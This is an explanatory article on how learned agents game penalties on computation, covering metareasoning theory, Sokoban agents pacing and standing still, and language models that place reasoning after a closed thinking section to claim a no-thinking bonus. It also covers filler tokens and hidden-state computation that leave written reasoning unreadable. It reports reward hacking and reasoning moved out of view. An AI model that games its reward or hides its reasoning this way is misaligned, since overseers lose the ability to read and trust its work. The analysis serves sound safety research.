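# How learned agents game penalties on computation

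## Charging an agent for thinking, and what counts as gaming the charge

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent may be a network that plays a board game or a language model that answers mathematics questions. Either can often do better by computing for longer before choosing a move or an answer, but computing takes time, electricity and money. Designers therefore often add a computation penalty, a term in the training objective that lowers the reward as the agent uses more of some measurable kind of computation. They hope the agent will learn to compute for longer only when doing so improves its results.

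A penalty on computation affects only the computation it counts. An agent can lower the count by finding a shorter route to the same answer. It can also do the work somewhere the penalty doesn't count, write its reasoning in a form too compressed for people to follow, or stop reasoning and guess. Training may lead an agent to do any of these even if nothing in the agent could be called an intention.

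### The value of a computation

The idea of weighing thought against its cost is much older than language models. Russell and Wefald gave it its standard form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do, and its central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates the definition for a computation c that an agent could perform in its present state of belief b:

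VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in decision quality − cost of computing

Both terms cover c together with the best continuation after it, because the first half of a proof may improve no decision by itself and still be worth doing for the sake of the second half. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs and compares the available computations again. According to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), it should stop thinking and act once no computation has positive value.

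The rule is awkward to apply literally, because working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian trace the general aim to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 described a rationality that takes "deliberation costs" into account. They object that choosing what to think about is often harder than the original problem, and propose instead to judge whole programs by how well they do on a given machine across the situations they will meet. Training with a computation penalty is closer to this approach, because the training algorithm shapes the agent's habits in advance and the agent need not calculate the value of each thought.

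### What a language model spends

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces them one at a time. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate tokens that a model writes before its final answer. To produce each token, the model also uses a hidden state, which consists of the network's internal activations. These are long lists of numbers that carry information through the computation but never appear as text, so only some of the model's work is visible in what it writes.

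Most penalties on language models count tokens, so they are length penalties. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give the practical reasons for penalizing length. In the usual architecture, the computation needed for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, grows with the square of the length, and the model's memory use grows in proportion to the length. Long answers also keep users waiting, add to carbon emissions and can force a company to serve its model at a loss.

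Some of the reasoning that models produce is wasted. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) describe models that restate earlier arguments and verify conclusions already settled. They trained a small add-on to decide after each paragraph of reasoning whether to stop, which cut generation length by 20 to 60% on mathematics benchmarks with little loss of accuracy. So shorter reasoning after training with a penalty is not by itself evidence of gaming.

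### The objective, and where the count can go wrong

In its simplest form the objective is

reward = task reward − λ × M

where M is the measured cost, the computation that the penalty counts, and λ is the price of one unit. Ehab and colleagues use this form for their stopping rule, with accuracy as the task reward and tokens as the cost, and they read λ as the gain in expected accuracy that would justify one more token. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) uses the same objective but charges for the total number of tokens, including those of the answer.

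An agent usually has several places in which to compute: its written reasoning, its final answer, its actions, its calls to outside tools, its hidden state. Call each of these a channel, and let c₁ to cₙ be the computation in each, in some common unit such as seconds or arithmetic operations. Then

M = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

total cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The designers choose the weights w, whether or not they do so deliberately. A channel that nobody counts has weight zero, so the agent can compute there without penalty.

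Suppose a model writes 600 tokens of working, all charged at weight one. The reward rises by 600λ if the model learns to leave out redundant working, and by the same amount if it learns to do necessary working in an uncharged channel. Moving computation from a penalised channel to one with a lower or zero penalty is called displacement here, and in this example the objective doesn't distinguish it from a real saving. Displacement can raise the reward even when it increases total computation. If the uncharged channel needs the equivalent of 900 tokens to do the same job, the model uses 300 more tokens' worth of computation and the reward still rises by 600λ. In general, if k units in channel j replace one unit in channel i, displacement raises the reward whenever wᵢ is greater than k × wⱼ. If wⱼ is zero, this is true however inefficient channel j is.

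Economists know this problem from the design of employment contracts. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that agents distort their effort toward the tasks a principal can measure. A computation penalty has the opposite effect, because it charges for the measured activity and so agents shift effort away from it.

The obvious defence is to count more of the tokens a model generates. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey and audit of methods that cut reasoning short, counts tokens from the reasoning, the final answer, the probes that check whether the model is ready to answer, and the temporary answers produced along the way. Without the last two, a method could appear to use few tokens while using many to decide when to stop. In earlier work, models told to stop reasoning had continued in the answer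 section, so Ehab and colleagues forced the model to begin its answer inside the box that holds the final result.

Thinking is harder to measure in agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of benefit and cost to reasoning, tool use, gathering evidence and checking the outcome, all of which add to the time a task takes. A single tool call may both return information and carry out an action, so thinking and acting can't be cleanly separated. Even the four-part token count covers only what a model writes and gives the hidden state zero weight.

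### When guessing is the right answer

An agent that stops thinking when its computation is penalized may be responding correctly to a badly set penalty. For example, a guess on a question with two possible answers is right with probability 0.5, while thinking for 1,000 tokens raises the probability to 0.9. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, thinking adds 0.4 to the expected reward, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is below the break-even point of 0.0004 per token. At 0.0002 per token, thinking yields 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 from guessing. At 0.0005, it yields 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent does better by guessing.

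The agent that guesses at a penalty of 0.0005 has reduced both its measured and its total computation, without hiding any. This is exactly what the objective rewards. If the designers dislike the result, they have set the wrong penalty.

Now suppose the agent also has an unpenalized channel that can do the work of 800 of the 1,000 tokens with no loss of accuracy. At the same penalty of 0.0005 per token, the agent is penalized for only 200 tokens and scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the best score available. Measured computation falls by 80%, but total computation is unchanged. On a chart of accuracy against counted tokens, this would look like a large gain in efficiency. Raising the penalty therefore does not reliably reduce total computation, because a higher penalty gives the agent more reason to use the unpenalized channel.

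Break-even penalties are small in practice. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares one model, Qwen-4B, with its thinking mode on and off. It reached 77.1% accuracy at an average of 8,728 tokens with thinking, and 53.0% at 1,943 tokens without. The extra 6,785 tokens raised accuracy by 24.1 percentage points, which puts the break-even penalty near 0.000036 per token. Ehab and colleagues trained their stopping rules, on other models, at positive penalties from 0.0002 down to 0.000001 per token. For Qwen-4B, the highest of these would favour not thinking and the lowest would favour thinking. The comparison is rough because a policy that can stop partway has more than two options, and because the average combines easy questions, where thinking adds almost nothing, with hard ones, where the answer depends on it.

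There is also no settled way to choose the size of the penalty. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) penalized a network for its internal steps with a "ponder cost". He set the size of this penalty by hand and found the network's behaviour quite sensitive to it. He suggested that a more principled choice would be possible where computing time and error can be put on one scale, for instance if the financial cost of both were known, but often there is no such scale.

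The classic example of a badly set penalty comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent moves through a grid four squares wide and three high, with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Every square that is not an exit carries a penalty.

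At a charge of 0.04, the best policy takes the long way round to avoid slipping into the losing exit (−1). Between 0.0850 and 0.4278, it takes the shortest route to the winning exit (+1) despite that risk. Above 1.6284, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the losing one. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works out this last policy square by square. From the starting corner, it leads directly into the losing exit. It still leads to the winning exit from only some squares, including the one beside the losing exit on its open side.

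The losing exit is four moves from the start and the winning exit is five. The winning exit is worth 2 more, so without slips the fifth move stops being worthwhile once the charge per move exceeds 2. With slips, the switch happens at a lower charge. The agent then loses on purpose, even though its policy is optimal and the grid has no uncounted channel. This example charges for movement rather than thought, but the same logic applies to the guess.

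### A standard length penalty

Arora and Zanette's reward is a good reference point because it avoids some of these troubles. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt earns

reward = correct × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

Here "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number z is the attempt's length in tokens minus the mean length of the correct attempts at that question, all divided by the standard deviation of those correct attempts' lengths. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

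With α at 0.2, a correct attempt of average length receives a reward of 0.90. The reward is about 0.95 if the attempt is one standard deviation shorter than average and about 0.85 if it is one standard deviation longer. A wrong attempt receives zero whatever its length, so this is a correct-only penalty.

Because the discount can never exceed α, every correct attempt earns more than every wrong one, however long it is. In the guessing example, the thinking policy earns at least 0.9 × (1 − α) on average and the guess at most 0.5, so no α below about 0.44 makes guessing the better policy. The protection is weaker when thinking helps only a little. Suppose thinking raises the chance of being right from 0.90 to 0.92 but moves the attempt's length from one standard deviation below average to one above. At α = 0.2, the quick policy then earns about 0.85 and the careful one about 0.79, so the model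 earns more by thinking less, even though its accuracy falls by two points.

Standardisation also makes the penalty per token differ from question to question. Near the average length, it is α divided by four times the standard deviation of the correct attempts' lengths. With α at 0.2, the penalty is 0.00005 per token when that standard deviation is 1,000 tokens, and 0.0005 when it is 100. Arora and Zanette standardised lengths so that hard questions, which need long reasoning, would not be penalised disproportionately.

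On a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, the method cut tokens by about half on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, with similar accuracy. It cut them by 30% on the harder MATH set, with a 1% loss in accuracy, and by 16% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a slight gain. Training took only 100 reinforcement-learning steps. The savings were largest on the easiest problems, as one would expect if the model was cutting unnecessary reasoning rather than gaming the charge.

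Arora and Zanette also argue, in a simplified setting, that the best policy under their objective shortens reasoning without losing accuracy. They assume that the model can assign any probability to any response to any question. Such a model could put all its probability on a short correct answer and would never need to work anything out. A real network's chance of answering correctly depends on the tokens it has just written, so the result provides less assurance than it seems to. Their length count covers both reasoning and answer, so a model gains nothing by moving work from one to the other, but the count leaves out the hidden state.

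### Sorting the outcomes

A policy games a computation penalty when it lowers the penalty without making the saving that the penalty is meant to reflect, or when it lowers the penalty by giving up something that the designers wanted but the grader does not check. Measured computation falls in every row below, so it cannot be used to tell which row a trained agent belongs in.

| Outcome | Total cost | Correctness | Written reasoning |
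|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient thinking | Falls | Holds | Still readable |
| Displacement | Holds, rises, or falls less than measured cost | Usually holds | Shorter, with work done elsewhere |
| Less readable reasoning | May fall | Usually holds | Hard to follow |
| Collapse | Falls | Falls | Little or none |

The rows can overlap. A model that drops words and invents abbreviations may really save tokens, but its reasoning becomes harder to read. If it drops whole steps from the text and performs them in its hidden state, the shortening is also displacement.

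Collapse, in which an agent comes to deliberate very little and is correct less often, can have different causes. The penalty can cause it, as in the guess and grid examples, or the training algorithm can, by settling on a policy that scores worse than one it failed to find. Ehab and colleagues had the opposite problem when the penalty was low, because their stopping rule got stuck on never stopping. They fixed this by starting with a higher penalty and lowering it in stages. Scoring the thinking policy and the trained policy under the same objective and penalty helps identify the cause. If the thinking policy scores higher, the penalty did not cause the collapse.

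The third cause is a gap in the grader, which can operate without any penalty on computation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to judge whether content broke a rule, with a reward that checked only the final true-or-false label. Their explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving little except the label, and performance quickly plateaued. The paper calls this reward hacking, which is fair if the explanation was part of the task, although the reward never depended on it.

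## Moving deliberation into cheaper actions and uncounted text

An agent can move its computation to avoid a penalty only if it can compute in at least two places that are penalized differently. The best-documented case is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers could follow its plan as it formed and also change the penalty for waiting. Language models have many more places to compute, and the evidence about them is less clear-cut.

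### A network that walks in circles

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Planning before pushing any boxes helps because the player cannot pull them, and a single push into the wrong corner can make a level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and studied its internals in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, so every step of the game gives it nine layers of sequential computation. Because the network is recurrent, it carries a hidden state from each step to the next, and its computation accumulates across steps.

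The agent loses 0.1 points for every step. It gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off again, and gains 10 for finishing the level. It can move up, down, left or right, but in the original game it cannot stand still. The step penalty makes short solutions score higher than long ones. It also penalizes computation, because the agent must take another step to get nine more layers of computation.

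Those extra layers improve a plan that the network stores in its hidden state. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a simple linear readout to predict from the hidden state which way each box would later move, and it was more than 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the plan grows. The hidden state contains small maps of the grid that mark the direction in which a box will leave each square. Erasing what 59 of these maps had stored cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing 37 other maps cut it by 10.5%. The network extends the marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prunes a path that runs into an obstacle. A long plan therefore takes many passes to build, and the network can't always finish it before its first move.

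On some levels the trained agent walks in a loop without touching a box, leaving the puzzle unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing". Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a four-step loop reduces the agent's reward by 0.4 but gives it 36 layers of computation. Considering only the bonus of 10 for solving the level, the loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by four percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because an agent stuck in an unsolvable level keeps losing reward until time runs out.

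Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most of the loops started within the first five steps. On a harder set of levels, they compared steps inside loops with steps outside loops at the same point in a level. They scored the plan by how well the readout matched the agent's later moves. The plan scored 51% at the start of a loop and 68% at the matched steps outside loops. It then improved by 0.96 points per step inside loops and 0.60 outside them, and grew by 2.03 squares per step inside loops and 1.37 outside them.

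These comparisons show that the agent paces when its plan is poor. They are weaker evidence that it paces to improve the plan, because they were matched by time, not plan quality, and a plan at 51% has more room to improve than one at 68%. Two interventions test the cause more directly. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues showed the network the opening position six times and ignored the moves it chose. These forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early loops. In the second, when the agent was about to start a loop, they gave it as many thinking steps as the loop would have taken. On at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it would have taken after the loop for at least 30 steps, the median solution length in the training levels. In most loops, the agent evidently needed the time rather than the movement. Some of the remaining loops are probably accidents.

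### A discount for standing still

In the most informative experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with a fifth action, a no-op that leaves the agent where it is. The penalty was still 0.1 for a move, and it was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 for a no-op, depending on the run. Each run lasted 800 million steps.

A no-op gives the agent the same nine layers of computation as a move, so it can replace one step of pacing. This raises the reward whenever the no-op has the smaller penalty. A six-step stall reduces the reward by 0.6 if the agent paces and by 0.3 if it stands still at the lowest no-op penalty. As the no-op penalty fell, the networks stood still more often and paced less, while total stalling, counting both loops and no-ops, stayed about constant or fell slightly.

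Because that total stayed constant, pacing is hard to explain as clumsiness. If the agent had only been wandering, a no-op with a smaller penalty would have given it no reason to wander less. The constant total is also a little surprising, because a smaller penalty on thinking might be expected to produce more of it. Perhaps extra steps lose their value once the plan is good enough. The results of forcing the agent to think are consistent with this. Six steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit declined slightly beyond 16 steps.

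The result is weaker because the share of medium levels solved fell from 70% to 60% across these networks. Taufeeque and colleagues describe performance as similar, but a ten-point gap means the agents were not equally good, and the same amount of stalling may not have given them plans of the same quality. The count also leaves out loops after the agent has placed its last box. This is reasonable, since an agent in a locked level circles until the time limit and would dominate the count.

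Pacing in the original game is not an exploit. The agent incurs the full 0.1 penalty for every step, and its total penalty rises with its computation. It accepts this penalty in exchange for extra thinking, as the theory of metareasoning recommends. Pacing looks strange only because the game offers no other way to wait.

When the no-op carries a smaller penalty, the agent's total penalty falls but its computation does not, which is displacement. Whether this counts as gaming depends on why the penalty was reduced. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced it on purpose, to see whether the agent would take advantage of it. A designer who meant to impose a penalty of 0.1 for nine layers of computation, but forgot to penalize standing still, would see fewer penalized steps and no reduction in computation. The experiment shows that ordinary reward training can teach an agent to use the less penalized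 action without any instruction to look for it. The nearest counterpart in language models is filler tokens, meaningless text that gives the model extra passes through its network.

### Reasoning after the thinking section has closed

Several recent language models are hybrids with a thinking mode that can be switched off. In thinking mode, the model writes its reasoning in a section set off by opening and closing markers, and then writes its answer. With thinking switched off, the prompt already contains an empty, closed thinking section, so the model goes straight to the answer, but it can still reason there.

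Released hybrid models reason in their answers with thinking turned off, even before anyone trains them further. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested one such model, Qwen3-8B, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With thinking on, the model scored 63% and wrote 11,394 tokens on average. With thinking off, it scored 24% and still wrote 4,062. In one answer with thinking off, it used phrases like "wait", which usually mark a model checking its own reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the no-thinking mode of released hybrids as a softened form of thinking rather than a separate way of answering directly. A study that finds reasoning in the answers of a trained hybrid must therefore show that training increased it.

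In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the reward depend on whether the model uses its thinking section. Their method, AutoThink, gives a correct answer a reward of 2 if the model skipped thinking and 1 if it did not. A wrong answer gets −1 without thinking and 0 with it. They trained their models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. An attempt counts as non-thinking if the model closes the thinking section immediately, whatever text follows.

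The incentive this creates is easy to work out. Let q be the chance that a fully reasoned response is correct. If the reasoning sits in the thinking section, the response earns q on average. If the same reasoning comes after an empty thinking section, the response earns

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

which is larger than q whenever q is above 0.5. For a question that the model gets right 80% of the time, moving the reasoning raises the expected reward from 0.8 to 1.4 without saving a token. For one that it gets right 30% of the time, the move lowers the expected reward from 0.3 to −0.1.

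*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour in the released AutoThink models. After the first of AutoThink's three training stages, responses labelled non-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024, against 11,976 for those labelled thinking. In one non-thinking response, the model closed the thinking section immediately, then wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively", produced the closing marker again and gave the correct answer. The untrained model solved only 28.6% of the AIME problems, so by the arithmetic above the relabelling should have lost reward on most of them. The model may have learned the habit on easier training questions and carried it over to these. AutoThink's first stage also lowers the rewards of whichever mode becomes too common in a batch, which discourages the model from dropping either label.

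An obvious remedy is to limit the length of a non-thinking response. AdaptThink (Zhang et al., 2025) sets one limit for all questions. Gan and colleagues object that deliberation about an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one, so a single limit is too loose for some questions or too tight for others. They set each question's limit at twice the average length of the answers that follow a completed thinking section on that question, or at 1,000 tokens if no attempt used the section. The limit is based on those answers because a model that has already done its thinking has little left to work out in them. A non-thinking response above the limit earns a reward of −2, whether or not it is correct.

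The table gives Gan and colleagues' measurements on AIME 2024 for models all trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model.

| Training method | Treatment of long non-thinking responses | Tokens, non-thinking | Tokens, thinking | Share labelled non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, stage 1 | No extra charge | 10,845 | 11,976 | 22.8% |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | Longer correct responses earn less | 4,537 | 10,655 | 13.3% |
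| AdaptThink, default setting | One limit for all questions | 4,076 | 11,137 | 44.2% |
| Thinking-Based Non-Thinking | A limit for each question | 995 | 8,633 | 1.7% |

The last column shows that once long answers were penalized, the model almost stopped claiming the bonus on these hard problems and instead opened the thinking section for a reward of 1. It moved its deliberation back into the penalized section, much like the Sokoban agent's choice between two ways of waiting. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the model with question-by-question limits was also more accurate than AutoThink after its first stage, scoring 41.0% with 5,893 tokens compared with 34.5% with 8,140. The methods also differ in training length and other respects, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the limit.

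In a more controlled comparison, Gan and colleagues trained a second model with the same rewards but no limit, and counted how often words typical of thinking appeared in its non-thinking responses. The rate rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500. With the limit, the rates at those steps were 0%, 7.2% and 5.1%. The unlimited model's non-thinking responses also became much longer on the training questions. Over a few hundred steps, it had learned to reason outside the thinking section.

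### How much of this the price explains

Both models earned a reward of 2 for a correct answer without thinking and 1 for a correct answer with thinking, so comparing them isolates the effect of the limit but not the effect of the lower reward for thinking. Gan and colleagues did not train the third model needed to isolate that effect, one with equal rewards for both modes and no limit.

That third model is worth having because reasoning spreads into the answer even without a penalty on thinking. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking switched off throughout, rewarding correct answers without penalizing length. On 90 AIME problems, the largest model's responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Words such as "wait" increased from 1.3 to 13 per response.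 The same model with thinking on reached 74% accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues found strong signs that the model was reviving the reasoning it already used in thinking mode, rather than learning new mathematics. They identified a small part of the model's internal activity that separates thinking mode from non-thinking mode. Restoring this part to its original values while the trained model wrote removed 75% of the improvement. When they tripled the changes that training had made to the model's weights, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a thinking section, although no such section had been opened. The stray marker typically came 91% of the way through the response, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trace the shift to GRPO's comparison of attempts, in which the favoured attempts tended to look more like thinking, so training reinforced that style.

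Liu and Honavar (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Thinking Leakage*, using three models and three training methods. They took the average difference in internal activity between thinking and non-thinking modes and added it to the original models while thinking was off. Without any training, this recovered 92% to 110% of the accuracy gained by the best trained version of each model. Subtracting the shift that nine trained versions had acquired removed 42% to 79% of their gains, while matched changes in a random direction did almost nothing. The shift appeared under reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (where a model imitates example responses), and self-distillation (where a model learns from its own outputs). Liu and Honavar note that the remaining gains may not be a new skill, because a single direction may not capture all the reused reasoning.

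Switching thinking off seems equivalent to penalising it infinitely, with the reasoning moving to where it was still allowed. If so, a reward for correct answers is enough to produce reasoning in the answer once the thinking section is closed. A bonus for skipping the section can also give the model a reason to close it. It is reasonable to infer from the incentives and the measured behaviour that the bonus causes displacement, but neither set of experiments isolates its effect. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the model could not choose whether to use the thinking section, and in those by Gan and colleagues, the bonus was always present.

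The extra text can be worthwhile. Qwen3-8B gained 26 percentage points by using about 4,500 more tokens, so the break-even penalty is about 0.000058 per token. The extra text becomes a problem when someone rewards the model for an empty thinking section or reports the gain as an improvement in answering without thinking.

### When answers grow for another reason

Long answers after short thinking don't always contain displaced reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on open-ended requests such as writing and conversation, which have no answer key. A second language model scored the answers from −5 to 5. The thinking sections stayed about the same length while the answers grew rapidly. This resembles displacement, but the training didn't penalize thinking. Zeng and colleagues attribute the growth to the scoring model,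 since such models tend to prefer longer answers.

They responded by penalizing answer length, the opposite of AutoThink's approach. One part of the penalty applies to answers over 1,024 tokens and grows with their length. The other applies when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking section and reaches its maximum when the difference is 2,048 tokens. With both parts, the thinking section and the answer grew together, and the answers stayed shorter than before.

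Under the second part, a 2,000-token answer with an empty thinking section incurs nearly the full penalty for imbalance, which lowers the total reward by about 1.9 points. Writing 1,500 tokens in the thinking section removes that penalty entirely, whether or not they contain any reasoning. Zeng and colleagues interpret the longer thinking sections as a sign of more deliberate reasoning. They may be right, and the models did well on general benchmarks, but the comparison with and without the penalty was only of length, so padding would have produced the same curves.

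Experimenters can also limit the length of the answer when they measure the effect of thinking. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) studied a model that reasons before giving a judgment, and varied how many tokens it could use for thinking. All of the model's final judgments had taken fewer than 100 tokens, so it was allowed at most 100 after the thinking section. Without that cap, the model could have continued its reasoning in the answer when its thinking limit was low, and thinking would have appeared less useful than it was.

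### Tool calls, turns and comments in code

Agents that search the web, run programs or operate other software have still more channels for shifting their work. A designer can penalize each tool call, each turn (one round of output from the model and replies from its tools) or each written token. If the designer penalizes only one of these, the weights set out earlier predict which way an agent will shift its work. The following examples are arithmetic, not experimental results.

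Suppose a search takes two seconds, the model writes 50 tokens a second, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the designer subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each search and nothing for text, the agent can write 400 tokens to reconstruct a fact from memory instead of searching for it. This takes eight seconds instead of two, but it raises the expected reward as long as the chance of a correct answer drops by less than five percentage points. If the designer instead subtracts 0.0002 per token and nothing for searches, the incentive reverses. The agent now avoids a penalty of 0.08 by leaving out the 400 tokens, even if it then needs ten searches, which take 20 seconds.

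A penalty on each turn encourages an agent to make several calls at once, if it can. An agent that searches, reads the result and then decides whether to search again may need four turns and four searches. It could instead send ten searches in one turn, including some that the first result would have made unnecessary. The penalty would then fall by three quarters, while the number of searches would more than double.

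Comments in code are more like the hybrid models' answers. If a length penalty counts the thinking section but not the programs that an agent submits, the agent can write its reasoning in comments without penalty, and this reasoning can guide the code below it just as it would in the thinking section. This would be harder to prevent than an overlong answer to a mathematics problem, because programmers often want comments, and a limit strict enough to exclude displaced reasoning might also exclude useful documentation.

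Penalizing every generated token equally, wherever it appears, would remove the advantage of reasoning in comments rather than in the thinking section. The designer would also need to set a penalty on the tools' time to control how agents trade text for tool use. To establish that a penalty causes any of these shifts, experimenters would need to change the penalty on one channel, keep the others fixed and record the use of every channel, in an experiment like the one with the Sokoban no-op.

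## Computing in hidden state instead of written steps

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, can't deepen a hidden computation from step to step as the Sokoban network does. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, attention lets the token use what earlier tokens computed at the layer below. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down. To return a result from the top of the stack to the bottom, the model has to write a token, which it then reads as new input.

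A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at intervals. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how long the chain can get in between. They count elementary operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, along the longest path from one readable token to the next. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they calculate an upper bound of

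4370 + 8 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. At the model's maximum length the bound is 4,490, and doubling the text adds only eight operations. For the 27-billion-parameter version the bound is 11,662, mainly because that model has more layers.

Parallel computation has no such limit. Each token between the question and the answer adds another pass through all the layers, and each pass can process the question and store results for the model to use when it produces the answer. Extra tokens therefore allow more computation in parallel, even if they carry no meaning.

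A model can work without writing out steps by doing more computation within the forward passes it already makes. This adds no tokens, so even counting every output token doesn't reveal it. A model can also spread computation over filler tokens, such as a row of dots. A penalty on only the thinking section doesn't apply to fillers in the answer, but a penalty on total length counts a dot as much as a word.

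The two methods also differ in how much computation they actually save. A transformer does roughly the same arithmetic on a token whether or not its layers accomplish anything useful. A model that fits another step into an existing pass and drops the written version therefore saves computation, but people can no longer read that step. A filler token requires a full pass, so replacing 25 written tokens with 25 dots saves no computation and still removes the readable text.

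### Learning to use filler

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues, and separately Sachan, tested commercial language models and found no sign that they could use filler. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) reported in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. They then asked whether transformers were incapable of using filler or had never learned to.

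They trained a small four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list of digit strings add up to zero, digit by digit and ignoring carries. With 12 items, a model that first produced a row of dots reached 100% accuracy. A model that answered immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, despite making five times as many passes over its training data. On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, accuracy was 78.7% with immediate answers, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written steps.

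The skill was hard to teach. Models trained on filler alone reached about 71% on the first task, no better than answering immediately. To succeed, they also had to train on written solutions that split the problem into independent sums, which separate dots could compute in parallel. When each step of the written solutions depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, the models failed to transfer the method to filler in eight of nine runs. In the ninth, the model barely used the filler.

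Larger models have since acquired some of this ability without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics when the model wrote no reasoning. Redwood also found large gains among the most capable models on questions that chain several facts together.

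### Wider but no deeper

Filler has a theoretical limit. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) analyse a slightly idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers, and let the number of fillers grow as any fixed power of the input length. They show that this transformer can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve at every input length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power of that length. The gates compute "and", "or" and majority votes, and many can work at once. Fillers probably let the transformer solve more problems in this class than it could without them, but none outside it.

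Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, this rules out general solutions to several problems, including deciding whether two points in a network are connected, evaluating deeply nested logical formulas, and combining a long series of rearrangements. Tracking a ball under one of five cups through many shuffles is an example of the last problem. A model that writes down the ball's position after each shuffle can track it for as long as it can keep writing. Dots cannot replace those notes for series of every length if the number of dots grows only as a power of the number of shuffles.

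The limit concerns inputs of unbounded length, so it does not determine how many shuffles a particular model can follow silently. A network with 60 layers may manage quite a few. The exact class also depends on how precisely the network stores numbers. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), constant precision reduces it to AC⁰, which lacks majority gates. Changing the architecture can raise the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model can solve problems such as graph connectivity if it repeats a block of layers more times on longer inputs.

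A length penalty changes none of this, because it leaves the architecture alone. It could only teach a model to make better use of the depth it has. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) defines a related measure of depth that deliberately ignores length penalties and other ordinary training after the first stage. Among models with published weights, this measure closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

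Models may have room to move computation into hidden state. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes, and the length of question that models can answer at that reliability has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Model depth grew slowly over recent years, so much of the later improvement presumably came from other sources, such as model size and training data. We can't tell from the trend whether length penalties contributed.

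### What the filler positions contain

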